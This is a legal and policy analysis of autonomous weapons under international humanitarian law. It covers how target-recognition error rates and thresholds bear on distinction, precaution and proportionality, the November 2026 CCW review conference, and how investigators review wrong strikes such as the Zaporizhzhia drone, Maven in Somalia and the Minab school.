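The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgement to a machine. Because no one intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must make the judgement beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It finds a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

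Users must then make sure that any strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for changes they can reasonably foresee, such as refugees entering the area. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

Sari objects that this position leads to a dilemma. If only a person may decide whether the selected object is a lawful target, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because no person makes that decision after activation. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons. If the ICRC instead lets a machine match objects to a profile as a "technical task", it already lets the machine perform part of the legal duty.

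The ICRC's position avoids the dilemma when everything that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target. The user does not need to know which object the weapon will select, because the advance assessment covers every possible strike and the machine's matching adds little to it. A ship's gun that responds only to fast, incoming objects over an empty sea comes close to this. The more civilian objects that could trigger the weapon, the more the attack depends on how the machine classifies each one, and the stronger Sari's objection becomes.

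Both sides think that legal duties continue after launch. The ICRC says attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. The two sides disagree about whether software may carry out the remaining duties when no person can.

### What each view requires in the truck example

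The better classifier's average scores for military and civilian trucks are 4 apart. With the threshold set at 2.33, a weapon using this classifier in the area with 20 military and 10,000 civilian trucks finds 19 of the military trucks and mislabels 100 of the civilian ones as military.

On the ICRC's view, the commander may not launch this weapon, because the test results make attacks on about 100 civilian trucks foreseeable. The commander could raise the threshold, but would still have to assess what might trigger the weapon throughout its flight. The ICRC's wording "any and all possible strikes" seems to require a false alarm rate of zero, which no test can prove. Elsewhere the ICRC asks that the user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate, which allows a small risk, but it doesn't say how small.

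The easier way to satisfy the ICRC is to use the weapon only where there are no civilian trucks. The army could confine it to a road inside a military base, with barriers to keep other traffic out. The army would need to know that the barriers will hold for the whole flight, and it could not use the weapon against targets outside the base.

Sari's approach would permit a search of the wider area if the weapon could verify each truck well enough. Before launch, the commander would define the class, estimate the local base rate and set the minimum probability of being military that a truck must reach. The weapon would then apply that standard to each truck it met. With a threshold of 2.33, it would fall far short of that standard. Because civilian trucks outnumber military ones 500 to 1, a truck that only just passes has less than a 1 per cent chance of being military. The commander also could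 not rely on the operator's approval of the class, since that approval does not establish whether a particular truck belongs to it.

### How much doubt the law allows

States agree that an attacker needs some degree of certainty, but not on how much. Sari collects their standards:

- Norway permits an attack only if it is "more likely than not" that the target is lawful.
- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".
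- Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial".
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith, and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation".

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol is stricter than any of these. It tells attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Sari reports that many lawyers reject this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

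Only Norway's wording translates directly into a number, just over 50 per cent. The next table shows what three possible minimums would mean for the 20 military and 10,000 civilian trucks. It assumes the commander knows the base rate and the scores behave as they did in testing.

| Minimum probability for each truck | Score needed | Correct detections | False alarms | Chance of at least one false alarm |
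|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.55 | 13 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 90% | 4.10 | 9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 4.70 | 5 | 0.01 | 1% |

A weapon could apply the 50 per cent standard to every truck and still be likely to attack at least one civilian truck during the search. This may be acceptable if legality depends only on the decision about each truck. But the ICRC also considers the operation as a whole, and under that approach it matters that a commander who launches the weapon knows a wrong attack is likely.

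Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would cause. An attacker could then accept more doubt about a missile launcher that is about to fire than about an empty cargo truck. Like the cost rule for choosing a threshold, this approach would protect civilians unequally, since a family whose van looks like a launcher would have less protection than one whose van looks like a cargo truck.

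A programmer can't leave the standard open, however, because the software needs a threshold. Sari argues that a weapon that holds fire below a set confidence level applies the presumption of civilian status. In this view, whether that level is high enough is a question about the quality of the system, not about whether a human or a machine applies the rule.

The ICRC replies that a number can't capture judgements about a person's status, conduct and intent. This objection is strong for people but weaker for warships. A probability can express doubt about a fact, such as whether a truck belongs to the enemy's army, but not whether destroying the truck would still bring a definite military advantage once the brigade it supplies has surrendered. States could therefore set a minimum probability for identification and still require a commander to judge the rest. The minimum would have to apply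 to a probability tested in the area of use, not to a raw confidence score.

### Whether a good average makes one attack lawful

Suppose the enemy has 2,000 trucks in the area instead of 20. With the threshold at 2.33, the weapon's precision is 95 per cent, but this is an average over trucks with very different scores. A truck that only just passes the threshold has a 43 per cent chance of being military, which is too low even for Norway. The average therefore does not support the developer's argument that the weapon satisfies every national standard.

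Low average precision does not rule out every attack either. With 20 military trucks, precision at the same threshold is 16 per cent, but a truck that scores 5 has a 99.7 per cent chance of being military. If the weapon attacked only that truck, its low precision among low-scoring trucks would matter little.

An average also leaves out what the attacker knows about the particular case. If a surveillance drone has just watched a farmer load a truck with hay, a false alarm rate of one in a million is no reason to attack the truck, because the commander has direct evidence that an alarm in this case would be false.

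The Milošević judgment suggests a similar limit on arguments from the base rate. An army may use the local mix of traffic to estimate how much to trust a label, and it makes sense to do so. But a high share of military trucks on a road does not change the status of the civilian trucks there, and the army still has to verify each target.

Average error rates are the main evidence in a weapon review. They also help in assessing the reliability of the information, the second of Sari's elements. A commander who knows that 84 per cent of the weapon's labels are wrong can't reasonably rely on a label alone.

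One mistake does not prove that an attack was unlawful, either. The drafters of the protocol rejected a proposal to require attackers to "ensure" that they identify targets correctly, and instead required them to do what is feasible. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. If a well-tested weapon hits a civilian truck even though the attacker took every feasible precaution, the attack may have been lawful, although who is responsible for it is a separate question.

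### Proportionality

Recognition error rates do not measure the harm that a strike on a correctly identified target does to others. Two enemy fuel trucks could have the same recognition score while one is on an empty road and the other is in a market. The proportionality rule may permit an attack on the first but not the second. To apply the rule, an evaluator needs to know who is near the target, how far the blast reaches, and what losing the target would mean for the enemy. The ICRC also includes foreseeable indirect effects, which can be especially large when an attack damages civilian infrastructure in a city.

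Under this rule, an army cannot offset expected false alarms against its successes, for example by weighing one civilian truck against 12 military ones. Sari points out that proportionality applies only to attacks directed at a specific military objective. Hitting the civilian truck is therefore first of all a problem of distinction and verification. The ICRC's approach leads to a similar result, because planners may combine the military advantage of several strikes only if the strikes belong together, as attacks on the radars of one air-defence system might.

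For Sari, proportionality raises the same problem of timing as verification, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before the weapon has selected it. That leaves three options:

- The weapon sends its images to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself. Sari notes near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply, and that current AI can't make the judgements it requires.
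- The weapon holds fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the technology but gives up many targets.

The last option has its own error rates. Suppose the weapon recognises 10 military trucks, 4 of them with civilians nearby, and its software detects the civilians near 3 of those 4. The weapon will attack the other truck that has civilians nearby without any assessment of the harm. A camera also can't see people inside a house, so recall measured on people in the open would overstate the protection. Sari adds that a weapon can hardly avoid all damage to civilian property, which the rule also covers.

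The ICRC again calls for assessing every possible strike beforehand and keeping the weapon away from civilians. In the truck example, the commander would have to consider the worst place each of the 20 trucks might be during the flight. If one might stop in the market, the commander would have to exclude the market from the area or choose another weapon.

When an army can choose between several targets that offer a similar advantage, it must also select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Using a munition that ranks trucks by confidence score could break this rule even if the munition recognizes every truck correctly. It might attack a truck beside a school rather than one on an open road because the image of the first truck was slightly sharper.

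### Cancelling or suspending an attack

An attack must stop once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Whether an unsupervised weapon stops depends on what its designers trained it to detect. A munition whose software has no label for surrender will keep diving at a truck whose crew has climbed out with their hands up. The ICRC warns that using such weapons against people, particularly in large numbers, could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

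An automatic abort does not necessarily prevent an unlawful attack. The Harpy breaks off if its target radar stops transmitting, but a silent radar may still be a lawful target, and a radar may keep transmitting after its capture has changed its legal status. An evaluator should check which changes in the target stop the weapon, and how many of these match a change in the target's legal status.

The evaluator can also measure how well a human supervisor stops wrong attacks. Suppose the weapon mislabels 100 civilian trucks as targets, its link to the supervisor works in 90 cases, and in 80 per cent of those the supervisor recognises the truck as civilian and reacts in time. The supervisor stops 72 wrong attacks, and the other 28 go ahead. The evaluator has to measure the 80 per cent in a test with a realistic number of alerts.

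The ICRC wants designers to build weapons that users can monitor and deactivate. If that isn't possible, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it. Such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. An army also cannot excuse failing to take a feasible precaution by saying that its chosen weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a piloted drone could do the job and would let someone call off the attack, the law may require the army to use it instead.

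### New rules or existing law

Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of strikes they make, and would require effective human supervision.

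Restricting targets to military objectives by nature reduces error by excluding many of the targets that overlap most with civilian objects, and excluding civilians reduces it further by removing most of the look-alikes. Together, these limits would rule out the search among 10,000 civilian trucks at any threshold. They would also prevent autonomous weapons from selecting some targets that present law allows, such as a civilian-model truck that the operator knows is full of ammunition.

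The ICRC argues that its proposals follow current practice, since armed forces mostly use these weapons against objects such as missiles and radars. It also cites earlier treaties. States first restricted anti-personnel mines, and most later banned them after deciding that the restrictions had not protected civilians well enough. In 1995, states prohibited blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The ICRC argues that national weapon reviews can't replace a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules require.

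One argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies to every weapon. According to Jurist, Russia contends that this law governs autonomous technologies, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Some delegations in Geneva worry that a broad definition would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. A general standard can adapt as machines improve, whereas a ban on a class of targets would remain even if a machine came to identify those targets better than soldiers do.

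That flexibility depends on states reviewing their weapons honestly. Two states could declare the same weapon lawful even if only one of them had tested it with a realistic set of look-alikes. A treaty could make them use the same limits, but it would not improve their tests.

Sari takes a position between the two. He accepts a role for new rules but thinks states should specify which tasks a machine may perform, and under what conditions, instead of reserving all legal judgement for people. The Geneva group's June 2026 draft calls for human judgement and control without requiring constant direct control. Several delegations have objected that this idea is too vague and does not reflect an existing rule.

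### The November 2026 review conference

States had a chance to settle part of this at the CCW's review conference in Geneva. Beforehand, over 70 states backed the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

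The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a proposal. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that its supporters made repeated concessions on the last night. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the text no longer contained a promise of a binding treaty, but it still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

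The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes slightly further than the group's 2023 mandate, which covered only "a set of elements of an instrument". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist, citing a campaign group's count, says 98 states supported or were open to this.

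The decision does not ban weapons that target people or limit other weapons to objects that are military by nature. While the group is drafting, existing law still requires an army that wants to use an autonomous weapon to review it, verify its targets and be ready to stop an attack.

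## Reviewing strikes afterwards

When a weapon hits the wrong thing, an investigator has to find out why, because each cause needs a different correction. For example, raising the threshold won't fix an outdated target list, and newer satellite images won't prevent a drone from flying into a wall.

### Sorting a wrong strike by cause

Suppose a loitering munition that hunts military trucks has destroyed a civilian vehicle.

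| Cause | Example | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly defined class | The army defined its target as "any truck on the supply road", and the munition hit a milk tanker there | The written definition, its list of look-alikes, and who approved it |
| Confusion at a class boundary | The munition gave a farmer's old army truck a high score | The stored image, the score, and test results for similar trucks |
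| Large number of objects | The munition examined thousands of civilian trucks and mislabelled one | A count of the objects examined, and the forecast of errors before launch |
| Threshold set for another area | The munition attacked a truck whose score was too low for the local traffic | The threshold at launch, and the base rate used to choose it |
| Outdated intelligence | The army sent the munition to a depot that had become a market | The date of each image and report in the target folder |
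| Guidance fault | The munition chose an army truck but hit the bus beside it | The chosen aimpoint, the flight path and the point of impact |

The investigator can start by comparing the object the munition selected with the object it hit. If they differ, the likely cause is a guidance fault. If they are the same and people supplied the location, the investigator should check how old their intelligence was. If the munition chose the object itself, the next step is to compare it with the written definition. The milk tanker fits the definition, so the definition was bad. The farmer's truck doesn't fit a definition limited to trucks the enemy is using, so that strike was a false alarm.

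A false alarm can have several causes at once. A Patriot battery, for example, shot down a British Tornado because its criteria were too broad and the aircraft was not answering identification signals. Suppose the farmer's truck scored 3.2 on the better classifier, whose average scores are 4 apart. The army had set the threshold at 2.95 for an area with 5 civilian trucks to each military one, where a truck with that score has a 96 per cent chance of being military. It then used the munition where civilian trucks outnumber military ones 500 to 1, which lowers the chance to about 20 per cent. At the correct local threshold of 4.10, the munition would not have attacked. The strike therefore happened only because the truck resembled a target and the threshold was wrong. An investigator who has the stored image and the same version of the software can confirm this by running the image through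 it again at the correct threshold.

The number of objects examined can explain why some false alarm was likely, but not why the munition selected one truck rather than another. Investigators can also use it to judge whether a weapon is performing as tested. If tests gave a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent and the weapons have examined 10,000 civilian trucks, the army should expect one false alarm on average. If errors are independent, there is about an 8 per cent chance of three or more false alarms and a 0.4 per cent chance of five or more. If five occur, the investigator should suspect that the test was too easy, that conditions have changed, or that the errors share a cause.

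### Records that investigators often lack

A strike destroys the data stored on the munition, and strike logs can give locations that are wrong by kilometres. An army may not even know whether software helped to choose a target.

An American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian unintentionally. The chief technology officer of US Central Command had said that month that Maven helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI use in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed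 hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and says they have not covered the technology used to choose the target.

The strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. If the car was the intended target and a lawful one, he was a bystander and the recognition may have been correct. But if software or an analyst mistook the car for a militia's, his death followed from a false alarm and belongs in a different row of the table.

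Investigators also need to know what the developer trained the software on. An article in Just Security argues that people can recognise developing patterns of civilian harm only if they can interpret an algorithm's outputs in light of its training data. For example, if three wrong strikes all hit trucks with water tanks, an investigator would want to see whether the training images included any civilian trucks with tanks. The developer may refuse to show them because companies guard their commercial secrets closely, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes.

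A 2020 study cited by the Pulitzer Center found that most incidents of civilian casualties in America's wars since 2001 had not been investigated.

### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

The original report on the Russian drone that killed three people on 6 July 2026 appeared in The New York Times. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) writes that the drone was flying towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia when it crashed into a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

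Ukrainian drone experts, military officers and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drones flew without a pilot:

- They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells commercially for a few hundred dollars.
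- The computer's memory was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.
- The code showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

According to Kramer's sources, people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would itself choose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks". That makes it an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the destination.

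The evidence comes from one side in the war, though parts of it have outside support. Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers in them were its own. As Meduza points out, the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians.

On this account, the immediate cause was a guidance fault. In a false alarm, the drone would have labeled something else, such as a person or a parked car, as a propane tank and attacked it. In a missed detection, it would have examined a tank and failed to label it as one. The drone seems to have done neither, because it hit the wall while still trying to reach the station. It could have scored perfectly on tests of how well it recognized propane tanks, and the three people would still have died. Better obstacle avoidance or a different route might have prevented the crash,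 but a higher threshold would not.

To be sure of the cause, investigators would need the last few seconds of video, the label and score of anything the drone had selected, and its intended aimpoint. If those showed that it had turned towards people after labelling them as a tank, the cause would be misrecognition. Investigators can't determine this from the terrain images and the code, which show what the drone could do but not what it did on that flight.

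The choice of target class was a separate problem. Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects, such as the pumps and propane tanks of petrol stations. A propane tank at an ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless it is being used for military action. If the drone had flown over the wall and hit the tank, a tester would have recorded a true positive even though a lawyer might have judged the attack unlawful, and more people might have died. Calling the class "badly defined" may understate the problem, since an army could define a class precisely and choose it because it is civilian.

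### Somalia before and after Maven

Two American cases are often cited as evidence of what AI does to civilians. Both concern Maven, a decision-support system, so people approved the attacks.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study of American strikes in Somalia. Airwars, which has records of alleged American strikes there since 2007, compared the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, with the two years after. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, relying on the journalist Katrina Manson. The last row is derived from the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

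| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the increase in strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

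That second rise could be partly due to chance. It is a rise from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in 7) to about 31 of 153 (one in 5). Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a quarter of the time. This calculation treats the strikes as independent, and a few very deadly strikes would make the number of deaths even less certain.

American policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). The earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more. Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike.

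The rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and the loose rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017, when the loose rules still applied, would be fairer but would leave even fewer strikes.

Maven may also have caused some of the increase in strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets. If so, adjusting for the number of strikes would remove part of Maven's effect along with the effect of the new rules.

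Even a well-matched comparison of deaths would not measure recognition error, because a strike can kill bystanders after a correct identification, and a false alarm, such as a strike on an empty civilian truck, can kill nobody. To measure recognition error, a researcher would need to know which strikes Maven contributed to, what label it gave each target, and what the target really was. The record of which strikes Maven contributed to is classified. The Intercept itself concludes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

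Manson's book reports that the earliest Maven models detected objects in new terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. The Intercept does not say that these figures apply to Somalia, and Maven was first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told the reporters that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians". The Somalia figures neither support that claim nor show that Maven made targeting less accurate.

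### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It also relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

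The intelligence seems to have failed years before the attack. *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, says intelligence staff had long listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

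If these reports are right, a better image classifier would not necessarily have saved the school, because the mistake was in the list of places to attack. A missile guided to coordinates can hit them exactly even when the information about what is there is wrong. Reviewers could trace such an error through the dates of the images, the database entry, the analyst's correction, and the names of those who could see that correction. An autonomous weapon could repeat the error if its users confined it to the grounds of a former barracks and set it to attack any building there.

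Software might still have helped by comparing the entry with newer images. According to CCTV, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying defects in the intelligence. Staff who believe a program checks for old data may skip the check themselves.

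The case can't show whether strikes with Maven are more or less accurate than strikes without it, because there are few strikes without it to compare. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon has published no final conclusion.

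### Why official and independent counts differ

Official investigators have aircraft video, strike logs and secret intelligence. Independent monitors such as Airwars mostly use local reports, photographs, official statements and interviews with relatives. Neither has a complete list of the dead, and they can disagree over whether a strike took place, who carried it out, how many people died, and which of them were civilians.

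Military and independent counts of civilian deaths can differ greatly. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had acknowledged 5 deaths. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition accepted 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300.

The two sides can agree closely when they examine the same incident. In its report on civilian casualties in 2025, the Pentagon accepted three incidents in Yemen, all of which Airwars had referred to the military. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the Pentagon's count of 80 civilian deaths at the port of Ras Isa with Airwars' count of at least 84. For a strike in Sanaa, the Pentagon counted 5 deaths and Airwars counted 3 or 4.

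Most of the disagreement is therefore about which incidents to accept. Airwars found at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the 2025 campaign in Yemen. The Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in the three incidents it recognised. It recognised no civilian harm from that year's strikes in Nigeria and Syria, and its report left out the attacks on boats that the administration says carry drug traffickers.

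An evaluator can't correct for this by multiplying the official count by a fixed number, because the count for some countries may be zero. The Pentagon's figures for 2021 mostly matched public reports on Afghanistan and Somalia, but they included no incidents in Syria, where Airwars (2022) had documented at least 17 that harmed civilians. A military may also stop publishing figures, as US Africa Command did in 2025 with its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

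None of these counts measures false alarms. Most of those who died at Ras Isa were port workers, and the Americans meant to hit the port. A lower false alarm rate would not have changed the result, although whether the attack was lawful is a serious question.

### When nobody knows what the weapon hit

People who agree that a strike killed someone may still disagree about whether that person was a civilian. An air strike near Haramka in Somalia in October 2022 killed an al-Shabaab leader and reportedly a second man, Ibrahim Hassan Dahir. Local sources disagreed about whether Dahir was a militant or a civilian, so Airwars (2022) recorded the number of civilian deaths as "0–1".

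Official labels can change too. The American military first said that a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed five terrorists. A year later it admitted that the strike had killed a woman and a child. In another Somali case, The Intercept found that the military had classed a dead man as a terrorist without stating any link to al-Shabaab. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards could be one reason the military counted some civilians as combatants. If so, loosening the standards can lead to more wrong strikes and also keep some of them from being counted as errors.

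How reviewers treat unknown cases can decide whether a weapon seems acceptable. Suppose they examine 100 vehicles that a weapon destroyed. They identify 70 as military and 10 as civilian, and the other 20 are too badly burnt to identify.

| Treatment of the 20 unidentified vehicles | Share of wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| Count them as military | 10% |
| Leave them out | 12.5% |
| Count them as civilian | 30% |

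An army that suspends the weapon when wrong attacks exceed 15 per cent would keep using it under two of these methods and stop under the other. Leaving out the unknown vehicles assumes that they divide between military and civilian in the same proportion as the rest, which would be wrong if ammunition trucks burn more completely than milk tankers. The correction for reviewers' errors can't solve this problem, because it needs a verdict on every vehicle.

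The reviewers should publish the whole range, from 10 to 30 per cent, and say how many vehicles they could not identify. The legal presumption that a doubtful object is civilian applies to the decision to attack, not to how reviewers classify a wreck. But an army that had to presume a vehicle was civilian before the strike needs a good reason to assume it was military afterwards.

### Who is responsible when everything worked as tested

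Suppose a weapon with a tested false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent examines 10,000 civilian trucks and attacks one, killing a family. The sensor and the software performed as the tests predicted, and the commander used the weapon in an area where the army had approved its use.

| | What they decide | Evidence that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether to approve the weapon, and for which conditions | A legal review that ignored the error rate or left out obvious look-alikes |
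| Commander | Where, when and against what to use it | A forecast of wrong attacks that the commander disregarded or never requested |
| Operator | Whether to launch, and whether to cancel if cancelling is possible | A clear warning that came in time to stop the attack |
| Developer | The design, the training data and the results it reports | Poor test results it withheld, or an update it released without checking the threshold |

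None of this evidence exists in the example. The state is still the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for the acts of its armed forces without proof that a particular soldier was guilty. But it owes compensation only if those acts broke the law, and an attack carried out with every feasible precaution may have been lawful. Al-Rawi's brother told Airwars that the family received a letter of condolence from the Americans but no payment.

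One argument is that a known error rate strengthens the commander's responsibility. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the position that those who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for whatever follows. A test report makes this position easier to defend, because the commander could have multiplied 10,000 trucks by 0.01 per cent before the launch and expected one wrong attack. A hidden fault might excuse a commander who had no reason to suspect it, but a commander can be expected to know an error rate printed in the weapon's manual.

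The number of objects matters in criminal law because, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person can intend a consequence by knowing that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the weapon would be expected to attack 100 of the 10,000 civilian trucks if it had enough ammunition, and a commander who knew this could hardly deny knowing that some civilians would be hit. At 0.001 per cent, the chance of even one false alarm is about 10 per cent, which is only a risk. It is unsettled whether a court would treat near certainty that some unidentified civilian truck will be hit as an intention to attack civilians.

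The opposing argument is that an error rate divides responsibility among so many people that nobody is held responsible. The developer delivered what the contract specified, the testers confirmed it, the legal reviewer approved it, and the commander stayed within the approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds it hard to apply rules based on individual intent when no person picks the victim. He writes of the Zaporizhzhia deaths that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that when a drone flies without a link, nobody may be able to verify what it saw or attacked, and only decisions made before launch still matter for liability. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon causes unforeseeable deaths during such a flight.

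His argument is strongest for deaths that nobody could foresee. A tested error rate makes the number of deaths partly foreseeable, but not who will die. It is still difficult to connect one commander with one death, so it matters who approved the rate. If an army had to record the name of the person who accepted an expected rate of one wrong attack per mission, an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

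Responsibility can disappear in the same way when people make every decision. The Pentagon's inquiry into the April 2018 strike in Somalia, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that those involved had followed standard procedures. According to Truthout, the inquiry concluded that the victims' identities might never be known, although a reporter later met the woman's relatives in Mogadishu, who were still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them. If everyone followed the procedures and two civilians died, an investigator should examine the procedures and the people who approved them, and should examine an approved error rate and its approvers in the same way.

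Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build these weapons, and objects that the Geneva group's draft assigns companies no responsibility. Company liability would give developers a reason to test with realistic look-alikes. But a developer that honestly reports a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent does not control whether an army uses the weapon among 10,000 trucks or a million. Making the developer pay for every false alarm would hold it liable for the commander's choice. A narrower rule could hold developers liable for errors they concealed or should have found, and have the state compensate the victims of errors it knew about and accepted.
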